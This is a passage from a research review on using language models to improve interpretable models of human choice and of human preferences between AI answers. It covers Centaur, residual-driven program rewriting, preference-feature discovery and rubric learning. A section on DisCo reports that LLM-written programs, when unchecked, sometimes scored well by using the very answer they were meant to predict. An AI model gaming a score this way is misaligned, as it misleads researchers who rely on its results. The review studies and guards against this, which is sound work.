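3. Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, receives these answers, the program's code and a description of the task, with a request for a program that captures the listed answers.
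4. The new program replaces the old one.

Binz and colleagues prompt Qwen3-32B to declare how many parameters need fitting and to write no explanation. The prompt contains only the failures and the latest program, so the language model cannot check whether a change worsens predictions that were already good. No step rejects a rewrite that makes the predictions worse. Binz and colleagues suggest that future work add well-predicted answers and performance scores to the prompt.

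The best program from thirty runs of five rounds each had an AIC of 71.7. The mean across runs was 80.7, only about half a standard deviation worse, which suggests that most runs ended close to the best and a few ended much worse. Centaur scored 72.5, and the 0.8-point difference is smaller than the 2 points the AIC adds for each parameter, so the two are practically level.

### The rule it found

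Several programs, including one of the best, give extra weight to the most reliable expert. Suppose the weights are $0.9m$, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, where $m$ differs between people. When $m$ is 1, this is weighted adding. In the example above, product A has a value of $0.9m$ against 2.1 for B, so A becomes the more likely choice once $m$ exceeds 2.33. Expert 1 then outweighs the other three combined, as in take-the-best. But if expert 1 rates both products the same, experts 3 and 4 together still outweigh expert 2 by 1.3 to 0.8, whereas take-the-best would follow expert 2.

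The team that built Centaur had already reached a similar rule by hand, with the same participants. They started from a strategy suggested by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which was to count the approvals and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. They then looked at the ten answers where Centaur had the largest advantage over this strategy. In all ten, people had chosen the product with fewer approvals but the support of a more reliable expert. They therefore replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average of equal weighting and take-the-best, and the AIC fell from 181.7 to 71.7.

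The automated method thus matched what people had achieved by manual inspection but did not improve on it. Binz and colleagues also cite a 2018 paper on blending the two kinds of strategy, so Qwen3-32B may have recalled the idea from its training. The study is good evidence that a language model can turn a list of errors into a sensible formula, but weaker evidence that one can find an attribute nobody has thought of.

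### Centaur as a reference model

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta, to predict people's answers in psychology experiments. They transcribed 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and ten million choices, into ordinary language and held out a tenth of the participants in each experiment from training. For the held-out participants, Centaur gave the actual answer a typical probability of 64%, compared with 57% for specialised models from the psychological literature.

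A ready-made reference saves researchers from collecting a huge dataset for each new question. The product study had fewer than 100 participants, far too few to train a network like the one in the Moral Machine study. But the product study was one of Centaur's 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues used only participants whose answers were not in Centaur's training data, but that data included other people's answers to the same task. Centaur therefore had an advantage that it would lack on a new kind of experiment.

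Centaur also has information that the choice model lacks, because it normally predicts each answer after processing the person's earlier answers in the session. The 96 trials came from 24 distinct pairs, so each pair probably appeared four times, and Centaur could often do well by repeating the person's previous answer. Qwen3-32B's programs received only the products' ratings. A gap in accuracy between Centaur and the programs can therefore come from the earlier answers, and a new product attribute might not close it.

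This is a real concern in other experiments. Centaur's builders estimated a noise ceiling for two of them, and Centaur scored well above it because it picked up patterns across trials. When they made it predict each answer separately, it only matched the specialised models. The problem seems to have been small in the product study, because simple programs with a few parameters per person reached Centaur's score without using the earlier answers. Researchers could check this by removing those answers from Centaur's prompt and seeing whether the list of gaps changes.

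Critics have raised the related objection that Centaur may predict well without using the task at all. Xie and Zhu (2025) found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that the model kept much of its accuracy when the prompt contained little besides past choices. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions, removed all context, or gave misleading instructions, and concluded that Centaur relied on superficial statistical cues. If so, a gap could reflect a habit in the sequence of answers, such as alternating between two keys, rather than anything about the options.

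Oh and Gobet (2026) give the fullest reply in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data, then removed parts of the prompt for eight of them in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over random guessing. But when the researchers also replaced the details of the stimuli and feedback with vague placeholders, the predictions became worse than guessing. The models therefore needed more than past choices and the layout of the prompt to predict behaviour.

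This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the objection, though it concerns smaller models related to Centaur, not Centaur itself. The result is also hard to interpret, because a model that had only lost information should fall back to guessing, and a score below that level suggests that the unfamiliar prompts also impaired the models' predictions. The score is an average over 27 experiments, so there may be exceptions. Oh and Gobet accept that past choices help a great deal in predicting behavior in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined.

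They recommend using such models to estimate the noise ceiling for the kinds of experiment in the training data, and regard them as unvalidated for other kinds. On familiar experiments, all fourteen of their models beat the best model without psychological training, but only three did so on eighteen new experiments. Someone who wants to use Centaur on a new task should therefore first check that it predicts people's answers better than the choice model does.

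The 0.05 threshold does not replace that check. With a useless reference that gave every answer a probability of 50%, the list would still include each answer that the choice model rated below about 48%. Those would include every unlikely answer that someone gave by accident, and the language model would be asked to explain them all.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought. This objection matters little here, because the reference only has to show which answers are predictable, and the program supplies the explanation. Oh and Gobet defend the same limited role.

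A more important objection, made in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, is that Centaur lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, reports critics' examples of Centaur recalling too many digits and responding with superhuman speed. If Centaur were the reference in a memory task, ordinary forgetting could look unpredictable and be left off the list of errors. The product task is less likely to have this problem because it shows all the ratings at once and demands little memory.

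### Choosing what to show

In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, Barlier and Skrlj (2026) address one gap in the earlier prompt by also showing cases that the model gets right. They predict which Kickstarter projects will succeed, which Amazon book reviews readers will find helpful, and which Stack Overflow questions are high-quality. Their starting model uses only tabular data, such as a project's funding goal or a review's star rating.

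In each round, a strong language model, GPT-5.4, proposes about 90 attributes that could be identified from the text, each with a name, a description and a short list of possible values. A cheaper model then assigns every text a value for each attribute. A search chooses from all the attributes proposed so far, adding the one that improves the predictions most, then the next best, up to a limit of ten.

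The errors are misranked pairs, which matches the use of the AUC as the score. For example, the prompt might contain a successful project that the model gave a 35% chance and a failed one that it gave 62%, with an instruction to propose an attribute that separates them. The prompt also includes three correctly ranked pairs, with an instruction not to duplicate what the model already captures.

The researchers measured the value of this feedback by running a second search with the same number of rounds and proposals. Its prompt listed the best attributes so far and the ones already tried, but did not include any pairs.

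| Dataset | AUC gain without pairs | AUC gain with pairs | Round in which the search with pairs reached the other's final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 0.0679 | 0.0731 | 3 |
| Kickstarter | 0.0212 | 0.0225 | 4 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.0752 | 0.0761 | 9 |

Both searches ran for 15 rounds. Showing the language model errors made the search much faster but increased the final gain by only 1 to 8%. Most of the benefit evidently came from the model's general sense of what matters in a title or a review, and from strict selection among more than a thousand proposals. The comparison can't show whether including correctly ranked pairs helped, because the second search included neither those nor the misranked pairs. The gains are probably slightly overstated, since the researchers took the misranked pairs from the same rows that they used for scoring.

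The method's greatest strength is that it can create inputs that the table lacks. The most influential attribute for Kickstarter was how specific the title's main noun is, which no column recorded. A program that only recombines expert ratings could never find such an attribute. This ability also makes the method suitable for AI-written answers, whose relevant properties are mostly in the text.

### Deciding whether to keep a proposal

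The AIC penalizes each fitted parameter but not the number of programs tried. Thirty runs of five rounds produce 150 rewrites, and the best of 150 will tend to look better than it is. The AIC also does not penalize what a language model writes directly into the code without declaring a parameter, such as a fixed number or a special case for one combination of ratings. Binz and colleagues used the same answers to find errors, fit parameters and score the results, so their procedure would not have exposed such a special case.

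*From Residuals to Reasons* (Rezaei and Krishnan, 2026) describes a system for ordinary prediction problems that ranks raw residuals without a reference model. One language-model prompt turns the worst-predicted training cases into a hypothesis in words, and another turns the hypothesis into a formula. The language model then criticises the formula using the training cases where it still fails, and revises it. The system uses a second set of data to choose which version to keep, and a third only for the final test.

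One task was to use the concentrations of a test-tube reaction's ingredients to predict how much protein it would produce. A linear model predicted too little when two ingredients, NAD and spermidine, were both plentiful. The language model proposed that they reinforce each other and added the product of their concentrations to the formula. This and further refinements raised the share of variance explained from 0.41 to 0.65. The share was only 0.35 when the researchers asked the language model to predict the yields directly.

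They also measured how much of the improvement came from making several attempts. With a stronger starting model, which explained 0.579 of the variance, the first formula raised the figure to 0.604. Generating ten formulas without criticism and keeping the one that did best on the second dataset raised it to 0.662, and ten rounds of criticism raised it to 0.728. Repeated attempts alone therefore produced nearly half of the loop's gain over the first formula, so a fair test of whether reading the errors helps needs a comparison with the same number of attempts.

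The language model's explanations were poor evidence. When Rezaei and Krishnan shuffled the names of the ingredients, the model gave an equally fluent biochemical explanation. Raters without expertise flagged 80 of 100 corrections made from shuffled names but missed the other 20.

Better evidence comes from invented data with a hidden formula that no language model could have memorised. All eight of the final corrections contained both of the hidden nonlinear terms, and none used the irrelevant variable. The researchers ran each of the two invented tasks only twice, but the results still convincingly show that language models can find real structure in residuals.

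A correction that passes the final test may still work only under the conditions that produced the data. Corrections learned from one batch of protein reactions improved predictions in 95% of tests on batches with the same protocol, but in only 3% of tests on batches with different ingredient ranges. A final test set drawn from the original batch couldn't have revealed this drop. The researchers also leave the starting model frozen when they add a correction, so the old terms may still contain part of what the new term should explain, as with the frozen cheapness weight in the flats example.

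A program can also score well by breaking the rules, for example by using the answer it is supposed to predict. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, built a system called DisCo to prevent this. Its Validator rejects programs that do this, depend on later trials, or give different results for the same input. DisCo bases its proposals on the best programs so far rather than on a list of errors, but its checks would also suit an error-driven method.

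The researchers tested the Validator on a planning task, scoring programs by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Like the AIC, it is lower for better models, but its penalty for each parameter grows with the number of answers. When they started with a simple learning model and turned off all the checks, the average BIC fell from 221 to 158, but 17.8% of the accepted programs gave inconsistent results and 2.5% used the answer itself. With a richer starting model, turning off the checks did not produce a similar drop, so cheating is possible but not certain. The programs in the product study could not copy the answers because they never received them.

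DisCo's other component, the Cleaner, looks for parameters that rise and fall together across participants or hardly vary between them. It prompts the language model to merge or remove them, and keeps the simpler program if it scores about as well as the original. This addresses the kind of redundancy that made the final Moral Machine weights hard to interpret. Two parameters can pass the Cleaner's test and still be hard to estimate, so a stricter test would be to simulate answers from known parameter values and check whether fitting recovers them.

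DisCo also scores programs on held-out data. It fits a program's parameters to the first half of each person's trials, scores the program on the second half, and then tests the chosen program on new participants. All five of its runs ended with a valid program in each of three tasks, compared with three out of five for GeCCo, an earlier system that let the language model edit the scoring code.

### Collecting new answers to separate theories

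All these methods search existing data, where two different programs may make nearly the same predictions. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoCog, which instead designs new choice problems on which rival theories disagree. AutoCog always keeps two theories, each with a description in words and a program. For each theory, a language model proposes an experiment that should favour it and a statistic to measure the difference. The system simulates both theories, looks for a design that would clearly separate them with 25 participants, and then recruits the participants online.

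After the results come in, a language model judges which theory did worse and why, and the system revises or replaces that theory. It tries up to ten revisions and keeps the one that best reproduces the statistics from all the experiments so far. Each program has to generate realistic behaviour from parameter values drawn at random from a declared range, rather than from parameters fitted to individual answers. This leaves less room for overfitting, though the code can still adapt to past experiments.

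Jagadish and colleagues ran AutoCog on the product task for five rounds, with two experiments and 50 new participants in each. The typical error of its best theory, in predicting the share of people who choose a product, fell from about 30 percentage points after the first round to about 10 at the end. The winning theory raises each expert's validity $v$ to a power:

$$w_i = v_i^{\gamma}$$

The rule counts all experts equally when $\gamma$ is 0 and is the same as weighted adding when $\gamma$ is 1. With validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, it agrees with take-the-best on every pair once $\gamma$ reaches about 5, because each expert then outweighs all the less reliable ones combined. The rule therefore connects all three strategies with one number per person, which is neater than giving extra weight only to expert 1.

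Jagadish and colleagues note that the new theory resembles the rule that Centaur's builders found by hand. This agreement across new participants and product pairs makes it unlikely that the earlier result was an accident of one small dataset. On the original product study, however, the new theory's typical error was about 19 points, compared with 23 for weighted adding, and the difference is not much larger than its uncertainty.

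A second run allowed ratings on a scale instead of simple approval. AutoCog proposed that each extra point matters less when a rating is already high, so a rise from 0 to 1 counts for more than a rise from 4 to 5. The researchers preregistered their predictions and tested them on 150 new participants. When one product had a one-point advantage low on the scale and the other had an equal advantage higher up, participants chose the first product 58% of the time (95% confidence interval 54 to 62%).

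Another prediction was that a preference would weaken if all the ratings increased by the same amount. The preference fell only from 77.4% to 74.5%, and the confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. The overall pattern still supports the theory, since participants' choices also matched its predictions more often than those of each older strategy on pairs designed to distinguish them. Diminishing sensitivity is familiar from prospect theory, an account of risky choice, but none of the strategies that AutoCog started from included it.

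The choice of experiments seems to have mattered. In simulations with known strategies, AutoCog identified take-the-best in all three runs whether a language model or a random generator designed the experiments. It identified a habit of repeating the previous answer in all three runs with the language model's designs and in none with random ones. These are very few runs, but *ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage over random experiments without using a language model. Its system trains several small neural networks on the data and chooses the experiment on which they disagree most. The system identified simulated learning strategies with a fifth to a tenth as many experiments as random designs needed.

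Éltető and colleagues also warn that designed experiments can do worse than random ones when the models behind them are wrong. If two theories ignore the same attribute, they may agree on the choices where it matters, and an experiment designed to find disagreements will then leave those choices out. Adding some random items to each experiment could expose the errors that the missing attribute causes.

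## Finding missing attributes in human judgements of AI answers

Companies that build chatbots collect training data by asking people to read two AI answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives any answer a score. The score is the answer's value, and the logistic rule turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person picks one answer over the other, as it did for the flats. Training sets the network's weights by maximum likelihood. The companies then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores, so the reward model's mistakes about what people want can affect how the chatbot behaves.

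A reward model is therefore a choice model, but it can have billions of weights and has no attributes that people can read, so it is better suited to being the reference model. To find out what people favour, researchers also need a simpler model with named attributes, but free text doesn't come with any.

### Attributes that nobody has listed

In the Moral Machine data, every possible attribute was a function of 42 recorded numbers. A pair of AI answers is recorded just as completely, but only as text. An attribute such as "refuses the request" becomes a variable once someone thinks of it and decides, for every pair, which answer does it more.

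Two answers also differ in many ways at once, and a single choice doesn't show which difference mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would assume the student wanted small classes rather than a university that comes earlier in the alphabet, but a standard preference model treats both explanations as equally plausible.

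The simplest way to find missing attributes is to ask a language model why people preferred one answer to another. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) gave GPT-4o 18,319 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two AI models, and told it which answer in each pair had won. It named 4,469 different preferences. The researchers merged these into 230 categories and kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. Clarity came up in 48% of the choices and thoroughness in 39%.

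The 21 categories cover more than 89% of the preferences that GPT-4o named, but this doesn't mean they predict 89% of the votes. GPT-4o can produce a reason for any vote, even an accidental one. When the researchers asked 50 people to guess why someone else had preferred an answer, the participants picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. This makes the reasons plausible but doesn't show that they drove the original choices.

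Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking for reasons to choose each option without revealing which one people chose. A language model condenses the reasons into a short list of attributes, then judges which of two options has more of each. For AI answers, 15 attributes captured about 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14 to 17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. The attributes therefore missed most of the variation between AI answers, though this would not matter if people ignored most of that variation when choosing.

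### What's In My Human Feedback

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-step method to find the differences between answers and then name them.

The first step turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that an AI model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a list $\Delta$ that describes how they differ, though no single number in it has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active parts, then approximates this difference as

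$$\Delta \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\, d_j$$

up to a constant. Each $d_j$ is a fixed pattern, which the researchers call a feature, and $z_j$ measures how strongly the pair differs along it. On average only four of the 32 values are not zero. A positive $z_j$ means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative one means that answer B does.

The second step names the features. GPT-5 reads five pairs of answers with large values of a feature and describes how the answers differ, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and picks the answer in each that better fits the description. The researchers keep a feature only if these choices correlate with its values more than chance would explain. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed, compared with 13 for the embedding's own dimensions and five for principal components, a standard way of summarising variation.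 The mean correlation over all 32 features was only 0.33, so many names are rough, and Movva and colleagues advise reading examples before relying on a name.

The third step uses people's choices for the first time. For each named feature, the researchers fit

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)}}$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ come from the data. Without the length term, a feature such as "uses headings" could take credit for a liking for long answers, just as the weight on cheapness absorbed the dislike of noise. The formula tests features one at a time, so a feature can still take credit for another one that tends to accompany it.

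Some independent evidence supports the features. In one dataset, annotators had written down why they preferred an answer, and the method never used these explanations. A language model judged that 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features active for that pair of answers, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

Measuring features before naming them also revealed attributes that were missing from a list of reasons. Movva and colleagues compared their ten strongest features per dataset with ten principles from an earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model reads individual pairs of answers and proposes principles. Across five datasets, 43 of their 50 features helped to predict choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. On the Chatbot Arena data, none of the principles mentioned formatting or a preference for unsafe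 answers, which were among the strongest effects.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

The first two steps need no votes, because they only describe how the answers in a dataset differ. Movva and colleagues call these differences the dataset's measurable preferences. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, no number of votes can show which values people favour. Expressed preferences are the differences that predict the votes.

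The attributes a dataset can measure depend heavily on how its makers produced the answers. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, and its pairs differ mostly in tone, style and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model prompted to write four answers with diverse values, and its pairs differ more in content, such as luxury versus budget travel. A developer can check how the answers differ before paying for any votes.

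An expressed preference can still be misleading. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves on the political left or in the centre. In one example, someone who asked for stylish outfits for a formal event got one answer about tuxedos and another about renting clothes to protect the environment. People seem to have rejected advice like this because it was beside the point, so the missing attribute is relevance to the prompt, and the weight on sustainability partly stands in for it.

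### Refusals on LMArena

The strongest effect in the data from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, was a dislike of refusals, with a change in win rate of −31 points. The paper's formula compares pairs in which answer A refuses more with pairs in which answer B does, so if the two positions are otherwise equivalent, the answer that refuses more wins about 34.5% of the time and its rival 65.5%. In the pairs with the highest values of the feature, one answer typically declined a toxic request while the other complied, and voters nearly always chose the one that complied.

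Avoiding sexual content also lowered the win rate, by 14 points, and the effect persisted when the researchers controlled for refusals or removed every pair containing one. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, the preference was reversed, and engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture has to compromise between their preferences unless it can identify which kind of voter it is predicting.

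Movva and colleagues then took the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, up to 1,000 of them, swapped the winner and loser in each, and trained a new reward model on the changed data. The original model was right 8.9% of the time on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test on which guessing scores 25%. After 1,000 swaps, the new model was right 46.2% of the time, with no clear loss on the other parts of the test. The same swaps raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rating on the site's leaderboard by 112 points.

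This small edit had a large effect, although the new model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The regression had already captured the voters' dislike of refusals, so the edit did not add a missing attribute. Instead, the researchers overruled the voters because they considered this preference unsafe.

### What the features leave unexplained

To measure how much the features capture, Movva and colleagues used all of them together to predict held-out choices, and compared the result with that of a reward model they had fine-tuned from a three-billion-weight language model. The table gives the AUC for five datasets. The Reddit data record votes on comments, and the other four record choices between AI answers.

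| Dataset | Features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

On LMArena, for example, the features' AUC is 0.200 above chance, and the reward model's is 0.216 above chance. The 67% is the average of the five percentages. Dividing the features' average gain over chance by the reward model's gives 65%.

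The middle column, for a logistic regression on the full embedding differences, helps explain the average gap between the features and the reward model. About a third of that gap comes from the autoencoder's reduction of 1,536 numbers to 32. A weighted sum of the embedding differences cannot capture the other two-thirds.

More features of the same kind would probably not close the gap, since raising the number from 32 to 128 did not improve the predictions. Movva and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist partly because an answer's correctness depends on the prompt. Their features describe only the answers, so they cannot capture that an answer is wrong, or that advice about sustainability is irrelevant to a question about clothes. On HH-RLHF, combining the prompt's embedding with the answers' in the regression raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below 0.789. The reward model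 may also have learned preferences for combinations of attributes. For example, people welcome a joke in a short story but not in medical advice.

Differences between voters are a less likely explanation, because the reward model isn't given the voters' identities either. Voters do have different preferences, though. In Community Alignment, writing an answer in prose instead of as a list lowered its win rate by 48 points overall, but the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators preferred prose.

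### Turning one pass into a loop

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, the autoencoder learns its features without using the votes, and the regression then weights those features to predict the votes. The method never uses the regression's errors to find new features. It therefore favours differences that are common in the answers, and it could overlook a rare difference that decides the vote whenever it occurs.

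A researcher could start another round by using the reward model as a reference model and ranking the smoothed residuals (the reward model's probabilities minus the feature model's). Raw residuals would be mostly noise because most pairs have only one vote.

The researcher would compute these gaps on held-out pairs, since a network with billions of weights can memorise individual votes. They would then read the pairs with the largest gaps. Suppose the answer that the feature model underrates in these pairs often corrects a false assumption in the prompt. A language model could then mark which answer does this in every pair, and the researcher could add the result as a variable in the next fit.

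HH-RLHF is the natural dataset to start with, because the reward model predicts much better than the other model there. On LMArena the two models predict almost equally well, so many of the gaps between their predictions would come from the reward model's mistakes.

### Criteria that change after a failed prediction

Some recent methods do re-examine their failures, but they use written criteria instead of weighted attributes. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) try to learn what an expert looks for from the expert's margin comments on documents. Their rubric is a list of criteria, each stating when to comment, what concern to raise and how to tell that concern from similar ones, with examples.

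1. A language model reads the comments in a set of training documents and writes a first rubric.
2. For each passage that the expert commented on, a language model uses the rubric to predict the comment, and lists the criteria it relied on.
3. Another prompt compares the prediction with the real comment, scores the match from 0 to 10 and explains the score.
4. A language model receives all these records with the current rubric. It can add a criterion for a concern that the predictions missed, split one that is too broad, clarify when one applies, or merge duplicates.
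5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for ten rounds. The researchers keep the rubric that does best on a second set of documents and test it on a third.

The records in step 4 include successes as well as failures, so that the language model has evidence of which criteria to leave alone. In one task, the training data were a single reviewer's 118 comments on seven research proposals. The first rubric had five criteria, all about faults such as missing citations and overly broad research questions. The revised rubric had nine, including one for literature reviews that list papers without comparing them and one for things the reviewer praised.

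In most tasks, scores on the training and validation documents rose over the ten rounds of revision. On the test documents, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the revised one, so revision contributed only 0.27 of the 2.03-point gain. When the records did not link each prediction to the criteria behind it, revision raised the average only to 4.78.

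The average also combines two tasks in which people wrote the comments with seven in which a language model wrote them from existing rubrics.

| Task | Comments from | No rubric | First rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | people | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Student essays | people | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Medical chats | AI | 6.62 | 6.72 | 7.31 |
| Six expert domains, averaged | AI | 1.41 | 3.91 | 4.15 |

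Most of the benefit comes from the six expert domains, where a fixed rubric had produced the comments. For the research proposals, the full gain of 0.42 is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The study is good evidence that the procedure can recover written rules, but much weaker evidence that it can capture an expert's unwritten ones. Another limitation is that an AI judge gave all the scores. Reviewers' comments do have an advantage over votes because they state the concern directly.

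Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, present Auto-Rubric, a system that has a language model write criteria for each pair of answers, explaining why the preferred one is better. The model then judges the pair using only those criteria. If it picks the wrong answer, it revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. On pairs from HelpSteer3, where people made the choices, the model picked the right answer 86.1% of the time at first, 92.7% after two or three revisions and 95.8% at the end. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the answers, the figure rose from 93.9% to 99.2%.

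These figures are weak evidence that the criteria capture a real attribute, because the criteria are tested on the same pair of answers they were written to explain, so one that merely described the winning answer would pass. The more useful comparison is on separate benchmarks, where the researchers varied how the system revised its criteria.

| Revision | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
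| None | 79.84% | 86.07% |
| Revised without checking the prediction | 81.98% | 85.79% |
| Revised until the prediction was right | 82.27% | 88.11% |

On RewardBench 2, rewriting the criteria without any feedback produced nearly all of the improvement, and the remaining 0.29 points are within the variation between runs. On RM-Bench, only checked revision helped. The evidence that failed predictions improve the criteria is therefore mixed.

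Auto-Rubric also lacks a central part of the residual method. It writes criteria for every pair in a batch, even if its existing criteria would already predict that pair. It then keeps the criteria that differ most in meaning from the others, without checking which ones predict choices. The system stopped after 70 pairs because further criteria mostly repeated earlier ones, but its criteria could still get some of the remaining pairs wrong.

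### More attributes or better weights

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) test the effect of starting with a long list of attributes. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources and listed 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy, humour and length. For each pair, 21 language models acting as judges decided which answer was better overall and, separately, which had more of each attribute. The researchers then fitted a logistic model, with one weight per attribute, to the choices recorded in each source, leaving the judge's attribute decisions unchanged.

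The table shows how often four of the judges agreed with the recorded choices on held-out pairs. For each judge and source, the six or twelve attributes are those with the largest weights in the full fit.

| Judge | Own verdict | 6 attributes | 12 attributes | 87 attributes | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 68.58% | 69.15% | 69.49% | 72.94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 70.94% | 71.25% | 71.58% | 73.50% |
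| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.26% | 74.21% | 74.29% | 75.65% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91% | 70.69% | 71.59% | 72.04% | 68.48% |

Six attributes give 70 to 87% of the improvement that all 87 do, and going from 12 to 87 adds less than half a point. The researchers chose those six after measuring all 87, so six guesses might not have been enough. Fine-tuning, which changes the language model itself, still did better for three of the four judges. Cao and colleagues suggest that an attribute's importance may depend on the question or on other attributes, which a single set of weights cannot represent. Movva and colleagues' results also suggest this. In both studies, combining attributes with each other and with prompts would probably do more to reduce the remaining errors than a longer list of attributes would.

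Refitting the weights takes few labelled pairs. With 256 pairs from each source, new weights improved all four judges by 1.7 to 4.1 points, while fine-tuning on the same number of pairs changed them by −2.1 to +1.9 points. With only 32 pairs per source, fewer than the number of weights, two of the four judges got slightly worse. For someone adding attributes in rounds, measuring the attributes takes more work than refitting the weights. Each new attribute needs about 100,000 decisions from a judge to cover the whole collection, because the researchers present every pair in both orders and keep only the decisions that stay the same.

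Of the 17 sources of choices in these results, nine record human preferences, and these contain about two-thirds of the pairs. Two record the preferences of AI models, and in the other six, the makers of a benchmark decided the right answer. The accuracy figures combine all three kinds, so a gain of a few points is not purely a gain in predicting human preferences. The judges' verdicts and all the attribute decisions used for fitting come from AI. People judged attributes only in a side study with seven raters and 23 cases, which was not used for fitting.

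Relying on AI for measurement matters most for factual accuracy and correctness, which are presumably the attributes people care about most. When two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed on 91.5% of the harmfulness comparisons that both had decided consistently, but on only 64.2% of those for factual accuracy and 66.0% of those for whether the final answer was correct. Random errors in measuring an attribute usually pull its weight in the model towards zero. A researcher could therefore add the right attribute and see little improvement because the judge could not tell which answer was true.

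## When refinement fits noise

Poor measurement can hide a real attribute, but it is easier to make the opposite mistake of adding an attribute that improves the fit even though it has nothing to do with what people prefer. Refining a model through its errors makes this mistake more likely because the researcher picks out the most extreme errors, considers many explanations for them, and tests each round's explanations on the same held-out data.

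### The largest of 10,000 errors

Suppose a survey has 10,000 items with 100 answers each, people are split 50–50 on every item, and the model predicts exactly that, so it has no real errors to find. The observed shares will still vary by chance, typically by 5 points, and the largest residual will be about 20 points, as large as the real errors in the flats example. About 18 items will miss by at least 16 points and look like serious failures. If the researcher puts any of these items to 100 new people, the new residual will average zero.

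When the model has real errors too, the top of the list is a mixture. Let $\tau$ be the typical size of the true errors and $\sigma$ the typical size of the noise. If both average zero and roughly follow a bell curve, the best estimate of an item's true error is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\times\text{residual}$$

If the model's error and the noise in people's answers each have a standard deviation of 5 points, the largest of 10,000 residuals would be about 28 points, and new answers to that item would show an average error of about 14.

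An easy check is to divide each item's answers at random into two halves, rank the items by their residuals in one half, and measure the residuals in the other. This removes most chance errors but not faulty records, because whatever produced the 99.4% share in the Moral Machine dilemma with 649 answers would affect both halves.

Ranking by smoothed residuals can also mislead, because the largest gaps between two models will include some of the reference model's worst mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues published four lists of the largest smoothed residuals, with twenty entries in total. On average, the choice model's predictions were 31 points from the network's and 30 points from the observed shares, so nearly all of the gap also appears in the data. Because the network had trained on many of the same answers, this check is not fully independent, but the network was too small to memorise individual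 dilemmas. The gaps were less accurate in the separate list of age dilemmas, where two of the five greatly overstated the choice model's errors.

### Attributes that fit by accident

Suppose the researcher takes twenty of the chance errors from the top of the list, restates them all in the same direction, and looks for something the flats share. Each flat has 50 recorded yes-or-no properties, each true of half of all flats and unrelated to the others. There is a 65% probability that at least one property holds for fifteen or more of the twenty flats. A researcher who noticed that most of the badly predicted flats were on the ground floor would probably also think of a reason for it.

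The statistician David Freedman gave the classic demonstration in *A Note on Screening Regression Equations* (1983). He generated a table of random numbers with 100 rows and 51 unrelated columns, and used 50 of the columns to predict the last. He then kept only the predictors that were significant at the very lenient 25% level and fitted the equation again.

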